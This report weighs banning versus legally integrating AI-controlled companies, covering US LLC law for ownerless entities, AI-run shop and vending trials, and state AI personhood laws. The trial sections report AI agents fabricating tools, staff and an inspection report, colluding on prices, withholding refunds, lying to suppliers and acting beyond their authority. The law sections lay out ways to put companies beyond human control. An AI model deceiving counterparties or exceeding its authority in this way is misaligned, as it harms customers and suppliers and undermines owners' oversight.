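# Whether to ban AI-controlled companies or bring them under law: coordination between countries and effects on innovation

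## What an AI-controlled company is and whether existing law already allows one

An AI-controlled company is a legal entity in which an AI system makes the business decisions without routine human approval, whoever owns the entity. Like any company, it can hold money, hire people, sign contracts and go to court. Legislatures have begun to decide whether to permit such companies, and they are moving in opposite directions. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) counts at least nine US state legislatures that had introduced or passed bills by mid-2026 declaring that AI systems cannot be legal persons. Delaware has drafted a new company form for AI managers, and Argentina's government has sent Congress a bill for "non-human corporations".

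A ban forbids people to form or operate AI-controlled companies, or forbids courts and officials to recognise them. Integration gives such companies a defined legal status with duties such as registration, capital and liability. The choice between them often depends on how much agreement between countries each one needs and how each affects innovation. Both arguments start from existing company law, because a ban changes little unless that law allows software to run a company.

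### What a company is in law

In law a company is a person, which means it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Shawn Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, calls this a convenient abstraction. It lets the law treat organisations, for many purposes, as if they were individuals, instead of having separate rules for how a partnership owns a building or answers a lawsuit. It also gives injured people someone to sue. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), when collective enterprises grew too large for the law to name a responsible party, the corporation provided one with a registered name and identifiable assets.

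Suppose Ana wants to run forty vending machines in office lobbies. She forms a limited liability company (LLC) called Lobby Snacks. An LLC is an American type of company whose owners can largely set its internal rules. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, she only has to sign a certificate of formation and file it with the Secretary of State. The certificate gives the company's name, its registered office and its registered agent, who accepts court papers for the company and passes them on but has no say in the business. The agent can be a Delaware resident, another company or the LLC itself. If the agent is an entity rather than an individual, the Code requires it to keep an office open often enough to accept papers.

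In a corporation, shareholders own the company and a board of directors oversees the daily business. The members of an LLC own it and can run it themselves or appoint managers. They set out who decides what in an operating agreement, which is usually private. The LLC's public filings need not show who makes the decisions.

Ana's main reason for forming a company is probably limited liability, the rule that owners are not personally liable for a company's debts. If Lobby Snacks owes a supplier $20,000 and has only $5,000, the supplier cannot collect the rest from Ana merely because she is a member. Bayern points out that this rule does not cover an owner's own wrongs, so if Ana carelessly builds a machine that injures a customer, the customer can still sue her.

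### Three degrees of AI control

At the lowest degree of AI control, AI advises human managers. At Lobby Snacks, an AI system forecasts how many drinks each lobby will need and suggests prices, and Ana approves the orders. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2021) calls firms that use AI as a mere tool "Traditional Plus" and distinguishes them from firms in which an AI system coordinates operations and gives workers their incentives. Lobby Snacks is not yet an AI-controlled company, although that depends more on what happens in practice than on paperwork. If Ana approves every suggestion unread, her approval is only a formality.

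At the next degree, AI manages a company that humans own. The system now sets prices, orders stock and hires the people who refill the machines. Ana collects the profits and can change the arrangement when she likes. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, 2026) proposes an entity of this kind, called the "A-corp". One purpose is to tie an AI's actions to a human owner. If the software cheats a supplier, the supplier can sue Lobby Snacks, which Ana owns. Another purpose is to give the law a target stable enough to respond to penalties, which is hard when AI agents can copy, merge and split. Arbel proposes that an A-corp own the computing power its AIs need, so that the AIs in control would have reason to share that control only with AIs that have the same goals. This is a prediction about incentives, and nobody has yet observed it in a population of such companies.

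An AI system does not need to hold an office for this to work, and it may not be able to. The Delaware Code defines a manager as a "person", and its long list of persons includes humans, trusts, governments and other companies but does not mention software. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, a law article on AI managers, adds that the managers of a corporation must be human beings, while other firms may have a legal person, such as another company, as manager. The article proposes allowing AI managers only in private, noncorporate firms, arguing that corporations are larger and can do more damage. Ana can still promise in the operating agreement that Lobby Snacks will do what the software decides.

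At the highest degree the company is ownerless: AI runs it, Ana is no longer involved, and no human or human-owned entity is a member or shareholder. Takings from the machines pay for stock, electricity and repairs, and any surplus stays in the company or goes wherever the operating agreement directs. In 2014 Bayern gave the example of a vending network whose software can hire someone to fill a machine, check that the work is complete and send payment. He suggested that some founders would give a business away because they enjoy the technical challenge, and others because they want a service that covers its costs without extracting a profit. Customers might also contribute money to start one. He compared the result to a nonprofit organisation that needs little supervision.

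*BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (Brooklyn Law School, 2025) describes a different design, which a clinic at the school explored under Wyoming's law on decentralised autonomous organisations. These are groups that pool digital assets and organise themselves through blockchain software. The AI would act as the LLC's managing member or hold a membership interest of its own. Unlike Bayern's design, this one needs a court to accept that software can be a member.

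Legal personhood is a separate question from whether an AI system is conscious or has moral claims on anyone. Lobby Snacks became a legal person on the day Ana filed the certificate, and nobody supposes that it feels anything. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* argues for AI personhood on the same practical grounds. It suggests that a judge might cut off a lawbreaking AI's access to computing power, which could restrain the AI even if it cannot experience fear. The state exclusion laws often conflate consciousness, personhood and moral status.

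### Bayern's route to an ownerless company

Bayern traces the idea of a company that owns itself to Meir Dan-Cohen, who in 1986 imagined a corporation buying back all of its own shares until it had no shareholders. In Bayern's account, Bitcoin later let software receive and spend something of value without a bank account in anyone's name. A program could then behave like an independent business, and the remaining question was how it could own a building or sign a lease.

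His answer, which he restated in Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, has four steps:

1. A human founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will act as an autonomous system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the equipment and the intellectual property that the system depends on.
4. The founder withdraws, and the LLC has no members.

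The legal person is the LLC, not the software, and the operating agreement gives legal effect to whatever the software decides. When the pricing system at Lobby Snacks orders 600 cans of lemonade, Lobby Snacks has ordered them. The software can be simple, as long as it has states or outputs that others can verify. Bayern thought an algorithmic escrow agent, which holds money until both sides of a deal perform, would be enough. Because a company that does not respond to a lawsuit can lose by default, Bayern proposed that the founder put a lawyer on retainer at the outset, with authority only to defend the company.

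Bayern argues that the scheme can survive Ana's departure, though most lawyers would expect it to fail at that point. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that several states had adopted by the time Bayern first wrote, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. But the act also lists the rules that an operating agreement may not alter, and the 90-day rule is not on that list. Bayern therefore reads the rule as a default that applies only if the agreement does not address the issue, which would let Ana override it in the agreement before she leaves. The official comment to the 2013 revision supports his reading, since it describes the act's grounds for dissolution as default rules, except for dissolution by a court or a state agency.

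Under the internal affairs rule, a company's internal governance follows the law of the place where it was formed. If one state's courts accept the method, Ana can form Lobby Snacks there and put its machines elsewhere, even if other states' courts disagree.

### The dispute over the founder's exit

Nobody in this debate doubts that Ana can form a one-member LLC or give it her machines. A mild objection to the operating agreement comes from Lauren Scholz, a colleague of Bayern's, who has argued that a contract that defers to an algorithm may be too indefinite to enforce. Scholz was not writing about this method in particular. Bayern answers that courts enforce much vaguer contracts and that a drafter can make this one as definite as necessary.

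Matthew Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argues that an LLC cannot continue once its last member leaves. As Bayern reports the argument, New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so a company without members no longer qualifies. Scherer also argues that the statutes assume throughout that members or managers are there to manage, that a founder cannot contract out of the dissolution rules, and that a dissolved company cannot go to court to defend its rights. More broadly, he argues that a company with no people in it is so far from what legislators had in mind that judges would refuse to recognise it, even if the text of the statute permits it.

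Bayern replies that a statute's definitions do not override its operative provisions. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute describes situations in which an LLC survives for a time with no members. Virginia lets a founder create an LLC with no members and, on Bayern's reading, sets no default limit on how long it may remain without them. North Carolina once required at least one initial member but later deleted the requirement. These provisions exist for ordinary reasons, such as letting lawyers form "shelf" companies in advance and sell them later. But they show that legislators have considered memberless LLCs, which is enough to defeat the claim that an LLC ceases to exist the moment it has no members.

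Whether an LLC can last forever without members seems to depend on the state. Nevada's statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires dissolution within 180 days after an LLC loses its last member, "or such other period" as its articles or operating agreement provide. That wording appears to let Ana choose the length of the gap, subject to the statute's exceptions. Scherer's position is stronger in Delaware. The Delaware Code defines an LLC as having one or more members and requires it to dissolve when it has none, unless a new member joins within 90 days or another agreed period. The text sets no maximum, so Ana could write in a very long period. But the exception allows for a delay in finding the next member, which is a poor fit for a company designed never to have one.

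Bayern has a fallback even if the LLC is dissolved. A dissolved LLC enters a winding-up phase that can last years, during which it can still sue and defend itself, and people who are not members may conduct the winding up. That is accurate, and Delaware's rules are similar. But winding up means closing the business and paying its creditors, so a company that spent a decade opening new vending sites during this phase would risk having a judge intervene.

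Bayern's practical argument is harder to answer. A court would face the question in a concrete dispute, some time after the founder had left. Bayern imagines a robot that directs an LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours learn that its owner is a company run by a robot. They may dislike this, but it is unclear what wrong they have suffered or what dissolving the company should lead to. Returning the house to the seller, who has already been paid, would make little sense. Delaware's provision on dissolution by a court raises a related difficulty, because it requires an application by or for a member or manager, and an ownerless company may have neither. As Bayern accepts, the state itself could still step in.

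The disagreement is partly about how to read the statutes and partly about predicting how judges would rule. Bayern wrote in 2019 that he did not expect answers to some of these questions "until we see the structures in practice".

### Ways around a missing member

Even if Scherer is right about the exit, that may matter less than it seems, because Bayern describes a variant in which Ana forms two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and then withdraws from both. Each company still has a member, as the definition requires, but neither has a human one. PBS's *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person* presents this version to general readers, with a different AI system in charge of each company, and warns that human rights and dignity would suffer if courts upheld it. Corporate law has long blocked a similar arrangement by denying votes to shares that a company holds in itself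 through another company, but LLC statutes typically have no such rule.

Another variant keeps human members but takes away their power. Bayern's extreme case is an LLC with 1,000 scattered members, each of whom receives a small payment for joining. Overriding the software requires 990 of their votes, and the founder has paid 20 members to vote no on everything. Four sympathetic friends would work almost as well if the LLC's agreement required a unanimous vote to interfere and they promised one another not to. People still hold the memberships, so the company is not strictly ownerless, but their position is close to that of a nominee, who holds an office or a share in name while someone or something else decides.

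A founder can also put a false name down as the member. Operating agreements are private, so an outsider would have to suspect the arrangement and then prove it. A rule requiring every LLC to have a member would therefore catch only founders who were honest about not having one. Bayern concluded that the law probably could not stop software from entering basic legal relationships even if it tried. That is too strong as a general claim, because the law forbids many things that are hard to detect.

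### From one company form to most of them

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, accepted Bayern's reading and extended it beyond the LLC. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of a large majority of the types of legal entity in most countries, including the ordinary Delaware corporation. Bayern had limited himself to a "thin" personhood covering contracts, property and lawsuits, and treated constitutional rights as a separate question. LoPucki also included among an algorithm's gains the rights that American courts have recognised for companies, such as protection from unreasonable searches and the freedom to spend money on political campaigns. An algorithm in control of one company could also form others and put more algorithms in charge of them.

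Contrary to Bayern, LoPucki thought such entities would prosper first in crime and would add to the danger that AI poses to humanity. In a newspaper article that April, *Algorithmic entities*, LoPucki (2018) reported a consensus among legal scholars that anyone can put an algorithm in control of a corporation without breaking any law. Given Scherer's dissent, "consensus" is too strong for companies with no owners. It is a fairer description for companies that keep human owners, since an owner who lets software decide still falls within the statute's categories. The claim about corporations is harder to reconcile with the rule that their managers must be human. Both can hold only if a human can serve as director while software makes the decisions.

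The argument reached a scientific readership five years later, when *Science* published *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* (Gervais and Nay, 2023). Gervais and Nay wrote that entities no human directs might soon enter the legal system as a new "species" of legal subject, and that the system was readier for them than many people believed. They proposed bringing AI inside the law rather than banning the development of powerful AI. Setting up a company around an AI system would give courts and claimants a definite target. Gervais and Nay also wanted developers to build legal rules into AI agents and to train other AI systems to check compliance.

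They based their legal premise on the zero-member LLC. Writing for Technical.ly, they pointed out that in some states an LLC can exist without a human owner, for example after all the partners have died, and granted that legislators were probably not thinking of AI when they wrote those laws. The example only partly supports them. Rules for when partners die show that the law allows a gap in ownership while someone sorts out the succession, but Scherer's objection applies to a gap designed to be permanent. Their case for giving AI a legal form does not depend on this point, because a legislature could create such a form openly, with conditions.

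In 2014, Bayern sketched some conditions under which a state could permit perpetual ownerless LLCs. Each LLC would have to pay an annual fee, provide a digital address where courts could serve it papers, and pay any judgments against it or stop operating. He remarked that this was very close to how states already treat LLCs. He also acknowledged that legislators could repeal the provisions he relied on.

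If a legislature neither bans AI-controlled companies nor brings them under law, it leaves the question to existing statutes and the courts. Ana's certificate of formation would look like anyone else's, and the Secretary of State could not learn from it that software would run the company or that she planned to leave. Whether Lobby Snacks could continue without her would depend on the wording of one state's dissolution rule and on how the first judge to apply it to such a company interpreted it, quite possibly after the company had been trading for years.

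## What AI systems have done when put in charge of a business

AI systems have managed vending machines, a shop and a café, all for human owners. People put up the money, signed the lease, employed the staff and stepped in when things went wrong. None of these trials tested an ownerless company. Most of the evidence comes from one firm, Andon Labs, an AI safety company that also runs a platform for autonomous companies.

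### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a 2025 trial in which the company let one of its Claude models run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The AI agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Staff from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, unknown to Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

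The shop lost money. One employee offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them and gave discount codes to people who pressed for them. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When someone pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly every customer was staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It did refuse orders for sensitive items and requests for help making harmful substances.

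Around 1 April, Claudius also began claiming to be a human who would deliver orders in a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not say exactly what triggered this. An owner can find bad pricing in the accounts and correct it, but a failure that nobody expected or can explain is harder to guard against.

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers a second phase, in which the shop did better. Anthropic switched to newer Claude models and gave Claudius customer-tracking software, a web browser and a constant view of what each item had cost. The business spread to New York and London, and weeks at a loss became rare. Much of the improvement came from simple procedures, such as requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. This raised its prices and made its promises more realistic.

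Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to supervise Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic suspected that the business had become profitable despite Cash. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, which is a reason to doubt that one AI system can independently check another.

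Neither agent was reliable about the law. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague mentioned the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 law that bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. Claudius also had no authority to hire anyone. It later took one employee's word that another had been elected chief executive and announced the result, and the humans running the project had to restore Cash to the post.

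Claudius never had access to a payment system, so a person had to complete each purchase. Anthropic concluded that the agents "still needed a great deal of human support", both with physical tasks and with getting out of trouble with customers.

### False statements and a $1 Cybertruck

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines run by AI agents in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The machines had taken more than $14,000 in sales, but no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs intervened regularly. Some of the report's examples come from a business with the same name as the one Claudius ran in Project Vend, so the two accounts are not independent.

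In the worst episode, an agent launched a "happy hour" with everything priced at $1 and accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. The agent estimated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 for $40 of revenue. After a customer questioned whether this was sustainable, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders. An ordinary business might find it harder to cancel such orders, because some of its customers would try to enforce them.

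Agents also made things up. One, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, described a purchasing tool it did not have and stood by the claim when an Andon Labs employee challenged it. Another, running on a smaller OpenAI model, invented four named members of a pricing team. When asked for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist, the same model produced a summary with a date, findings and a link. Andon Labs cautioned that deception is hard to tell apart from forgetting. It found that nearly all the clearer cases involved inventing something to please whoever was asking. Such inventions could still mislead a safety inspector.

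The report also contains some reassuring findings. No agent resisted maintenance or refused to be shut down, and in months of operation no junior agent tried to overrule the AI chief executive. Requiring a person to make the final purchase also worked as intended. Someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, but this requirement stopped any order from going through.

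Conditions in these offices were unusual for a vending business. Customers at each site tried to trick the agents, often several times a day. But most of the people a mistake could have harmed knew about the experiment, and Andon Labs was watching almost every conversation.

### Andon Market and the Stockholm café

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market on an ordinary shopping street in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood. An agent called Luna, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, received $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit. According to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026), Luna designed the brand, picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It runs the shop through security cameras, email, a phone line and the card.

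Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that its shops and cafés have no human "decision-makers". This seems fair for routine decisions. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna listed orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell art on consignment and changes to the staff schedule, all made without prior human approval. But Luna referred a problem with the checkout software to what it called the "Board", humans had to sign the three-year lease, and Moneywise reported that Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases. Andon Labs, not Luna, is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) described the attendants greeting customers and restocking the shelves.

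Soon after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that the founders thought this unlikely. It also reported scheduling mistakes and large unnecessary orders. By mid-August the shop had made sales but no profit. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and without a similar shop under a human manager for comparison, it is hard to know how much of the shortfall Luna caused.

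In August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training, but it had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote months earlier. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, though headlines described an AI firing a person. Lukas Petersson, one of the company's founders, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

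Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona. In its first week, Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Because fresh tomatoes were going off, it bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches. The baristas put such purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame". These errors did little harm because the staff could see them and knew better. A comparable mistake in a contract or a tax return may go unnoticed.

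### Fifteen businesses with no human help

In late 2026 Andon Labs had three of the strongest public models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, each start five online businesses (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments and web hosting. The rules barred human help and unsolicited sales messages, and required delivery within 24 hours.

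All fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first with an average loss of $89 per business; it made no sales but spent little on advertising. Other results on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* page include Santa Picked Up, which made four sales and lost $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs, which made two and lost $503. A business open only from Monday to Thursday would usually lose money under human management too, because it pays for advertising before customers arrive. The trial is therefore better evidence about whether AI systems can control a business than about whether they can make a profit. They chose a business, set it up, spent real money and sold things to real customers without a person approving each step, though Andon Labs had provided the capital and the accounts.

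In *Project Deal*, an earlier Anthropic experiment with a simpler task, AI agents bought and sold employees' belongings on Slack without consulting the people they represented. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and goods changed hands in only one. Closing a sale for someone is a small but essential part of running a business.

### Profit in simulated markets

Simulations let researchers test a model over a whole year and repeat the test. In Andon Labs' original simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model managed one simulated vending machine while a second AI system handled the physical tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The model acted as if its orders had arrived when they had not, failed to restock the machine, searched for a nonexistent support team and sent a formal notice closing the business.

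The current version, Vending-Bench 2, gives the model $500 and a simulated year. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds, and the score is the bank balance at the end, according to the *Vending-Bench 2* page from Epoch AI, a research group. Epoch AI also gives Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn. The other balances below come from Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard and its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and, for the older models, from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

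| Manager | Balance after one simulated year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Strong human strategy (estimate) | about $63,000 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Andon Labs |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Andon Labs |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Andon Labs |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Andon Labs |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Andon Labs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | TechRadar |
| Gemini 3 | $5,478 | TechRadar |
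| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 | TechRadar |

The best balance nearly doubled between February and September 2026, reaching about a quarter of the human estimate. Progress is uneven, since Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. The human figure is an estimate of what a good strategy could reach, not a person's actual result.

In *AutoVend* (2026), a separate benchmark, an agent manages a network of machines and pays for every restocking visit. Four of the five AI agents did worse than a conventional stock-control program that follows fixed rules. If Ana wanted Lobby Snacks to run without her, such a program might therefore be better at ordering stock, although it could not do other tasks, such as interviewing a barista.

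### Collusion, lies and unpaid refunds

The AI agents that ran businesses in real offices in 2025 were too generous, but in simulations the following year, newer models often made money at other people's expense. When a simulated customer asked for a refund on an expired Snickers bar, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed but did not pay, on the grounds that "every dollar matters".

In Vending-Bench Arena, the multi-agent version of Vending-Bench, several models run competing vending machines at the same location. Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel there that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

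A later contest put Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 broke 11 truces, against two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 invented rival quotes when bargaining with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 across six runs. Although Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, it later proposed price floors and dividing products between the competitors.

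Collusion varies from model to model. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another simulation. The three models that Andon Labs tested in September 2026 did not collude, but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments.

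The evidence on whether dishonesty earns a model more money is mixed. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives some evidence that it does, since Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. But Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers and still finished behind both models tested alongside it. The simulation rewards only the final balance, and a model may treat it as a game in which bluffing is allowed, so these results can't tell us how often real companies run by AI would commit fraud. They show what some models will do when their only instruction is to make money, which is close to the instruction Andon Labs gave Luna.

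The two kinds of failure also hurt different people. Selling a truck for $1 mainly harms the owner and, if the company fails, its creditors. Cartels and false quotes harm customers and suppliers, who had no say in whether software ran the company.

### Unsupervised work outside shops

Tests of other kinds of work show faster progress. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the test, found that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But a freelance project comes with a client, a brief and an end. A manager also has to decide which projects are worth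 starting and notice when one has gone wrong, and Luna and Mona struggled with these tasks.

Epoch AI tested something closer to that judgement in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). It gave six recent models real tasks from its own work, a narrow sample, and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and struggled to pick out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, a serious weakness in a manager who must decide when to ask for help.

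Honesty differs even more between models than skill does. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of test runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Nobody has established how these rates translate into decisions at a working company. Still, two companies with identical paperwork could behave very differently because their owners chose different models, and an owner could replace a careful model with a cheaper one without filing anything.

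## What a ban would forbid

A legislature that wants to ban AI-controlled companies has at least five rules to choose from. Each would affect Lobby Snacks, Ana's vending company, differently:

1. It can deny AI legal personhood. Software then could not own a vending machine or sue a supplier in its own name, but Lobby Snacks still could.
2. It can bar AI from office or ownership. Ana could not appoint the software as the company's manager or make it a member.
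3. It can forbid a company to operate without human control. Lobby Snacks would break the law if software alone ran it, whatever its papers showed.
4. It can refuse to recognise AI-controlled companies formed elsewhere. Lobby Snacks might then be unable to enforce a contract in that state's courts, even if the state where Ana formed it raises no objection.
5. It can forbid banks, payment firms and web hosts to serve AI-controlled companies. Lobby Snacks would still exist, but it would struggle to take card payments or keep its software online.

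AI Frontiers counts 12 US states that have considered exclusion laws since 2022 and four that had passed them by September 2026. All four deal with personhood, and none forbids software from running a company. AI Frontiers suggests that someone might therefore set up a corporation and have AI agents run it, even though the agents are not legal persons. Bills in Ohio and Wisconsin went further and barred AI from holding office in a company.

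The table applies each text to Lobby Snacks, first with Ana as its owner and then after she has left. It assumes the state's company law would otherwise let the LLC exist.

| Law or bill | Status | AI manages an LLC that Ana owns | AI runs an ownerless LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Not covered | Not covered |
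| Utah | Law since 2024 | Not covered | Probably not covered, unless the AI is itself a member |
| Tennessee | Law since 2026 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ohio HB 469 | In committee in mid-2026 | AI could not hold office, and its owner would have to supervise it | AI could not hold office, and the company might have to supervise itself |
| Wisconsin AB 959 | Dead | AI could not be an officer or director | AI could not be an officer or director |

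### The four enacted laws

The Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2023) provides that artificial intelligence, "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". If software manages Lobby Snacks, the legal person is still the company, so the law does not apply. The same reasoning protects Lobby Snacks if it has no owner, but less securely, because an opponent could argue that a company made up only of software is itself an AI. The statute also preserves the status of businesses that Idaho recognised before 1 July 2022, which on a narrow reading leaves newer companies without the same protection.

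*Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) cites a 2024 article in which Linda Halsey urged Idaho to repeal its ban on AI personhood, arguing that the ban conflicts with the corporate personhood of "autonomous corporations" that operate through AI.

Utah's wording is broader. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any "governmental entity" to grant AI legal personhood or recognise AI as having it. It defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of a human being or any other legal person, which would include a company. *Utah Code § 63G-32-101* (2024) defines governmental entities as the courts, the Legislature, local lawmaking bodies and agencies that make rules or decide cases. The law therefore binds officials and judges, and Ana would not break it by putting software in charge.

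It could still block the Brooklyn Law School clinic's design, because a Utah court could not recognise an AI's membership interest in an LLC. Bayern's memberless LLC avoids this problem because it does not require a court to recognise any right held by the software. Since the definition also covers obligations, a Utah court could not order the AI to pay damages, and a cheated supplier would have to sue Lobby Snacks or a human.

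The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has asked a court to strike down the Utah law. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review. A win for the group would change little for Lobby Snacks, because its personhood comes from company law.

North Dakota came close to a much broader rule. The Legislative Assembly's original bill listed corporations alongside AI among the things that "may not be granted personhood", with a separate section to protect business entities. Legislators replaced that text with a definition of "person", which in *House Bill No. 1361* as enacted includes an organisation and excludes AI. The state's *Other general definitions* defines an organisation to include an LLC or "any legal or commercial entity", so Lobby Snacks qualifies with or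 without Ana.

As Liebman points out, North Dakota's law is a rule for reading the word "person" in other statutes and does not prohibit anyone from granting AI personhood. AI Frontiers therefore overstates the law's effect when it describes all four laws as bans on AI personhood.

Tennessee also chose a definition. As filed, *Tennessee Senate Bill SB0837* (2025) defined "person" to include a corporation, firm or company and to exclude AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine". The two chambers approved the measure by 93 votes to 2 and 26 votes to 6, according to *HB 849* (2025) on the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The law firm Orrick gives the law's effective date as 23 April 2026 and reports that it also excludes AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person". FastDemocracy's summary of the enacted version mentions only "person". Lobby Snacks is a company,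 so this difference does not affect it.

The sponsors still had companies in mind. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites the appointment of AI-powered robots as chief executives as one reason for the bill. Changing the definition of "person" does not directly prevent such an appointment, but it may do so indirectly where another statute requires a manager to be a "person". Even then, Ana could name herself as manager and continue to do whatever the software decided.

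### Bills that bar AI from office

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and forbid them to marry. It would also bar them from serving as an officer, director or manager, or in a "similar role", in any legal entity, and would make any such appointment void.

If Ana named the software as manager of Lobby Snacks, the bill would void the appointment. If she named herself manager but left the software in charge, a court might still find a breach, because the words "similar role" are broad. But the bill enforces this rule only by voiding the appointment, and here there would be no appointment of the software to void. The bill sets no fine, does not dissolve the company and has no provision on contracts the software has already made.

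Its duty of supervision might do more. Owners of an AI system would have to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" if its outputs could reasonably affect human welfare, property or public safety, and failing to supervise it could count as negligence. Of these six texts, this one comes closest to requiring human control. It would give Ana a reason to watch the software while she owns the company.

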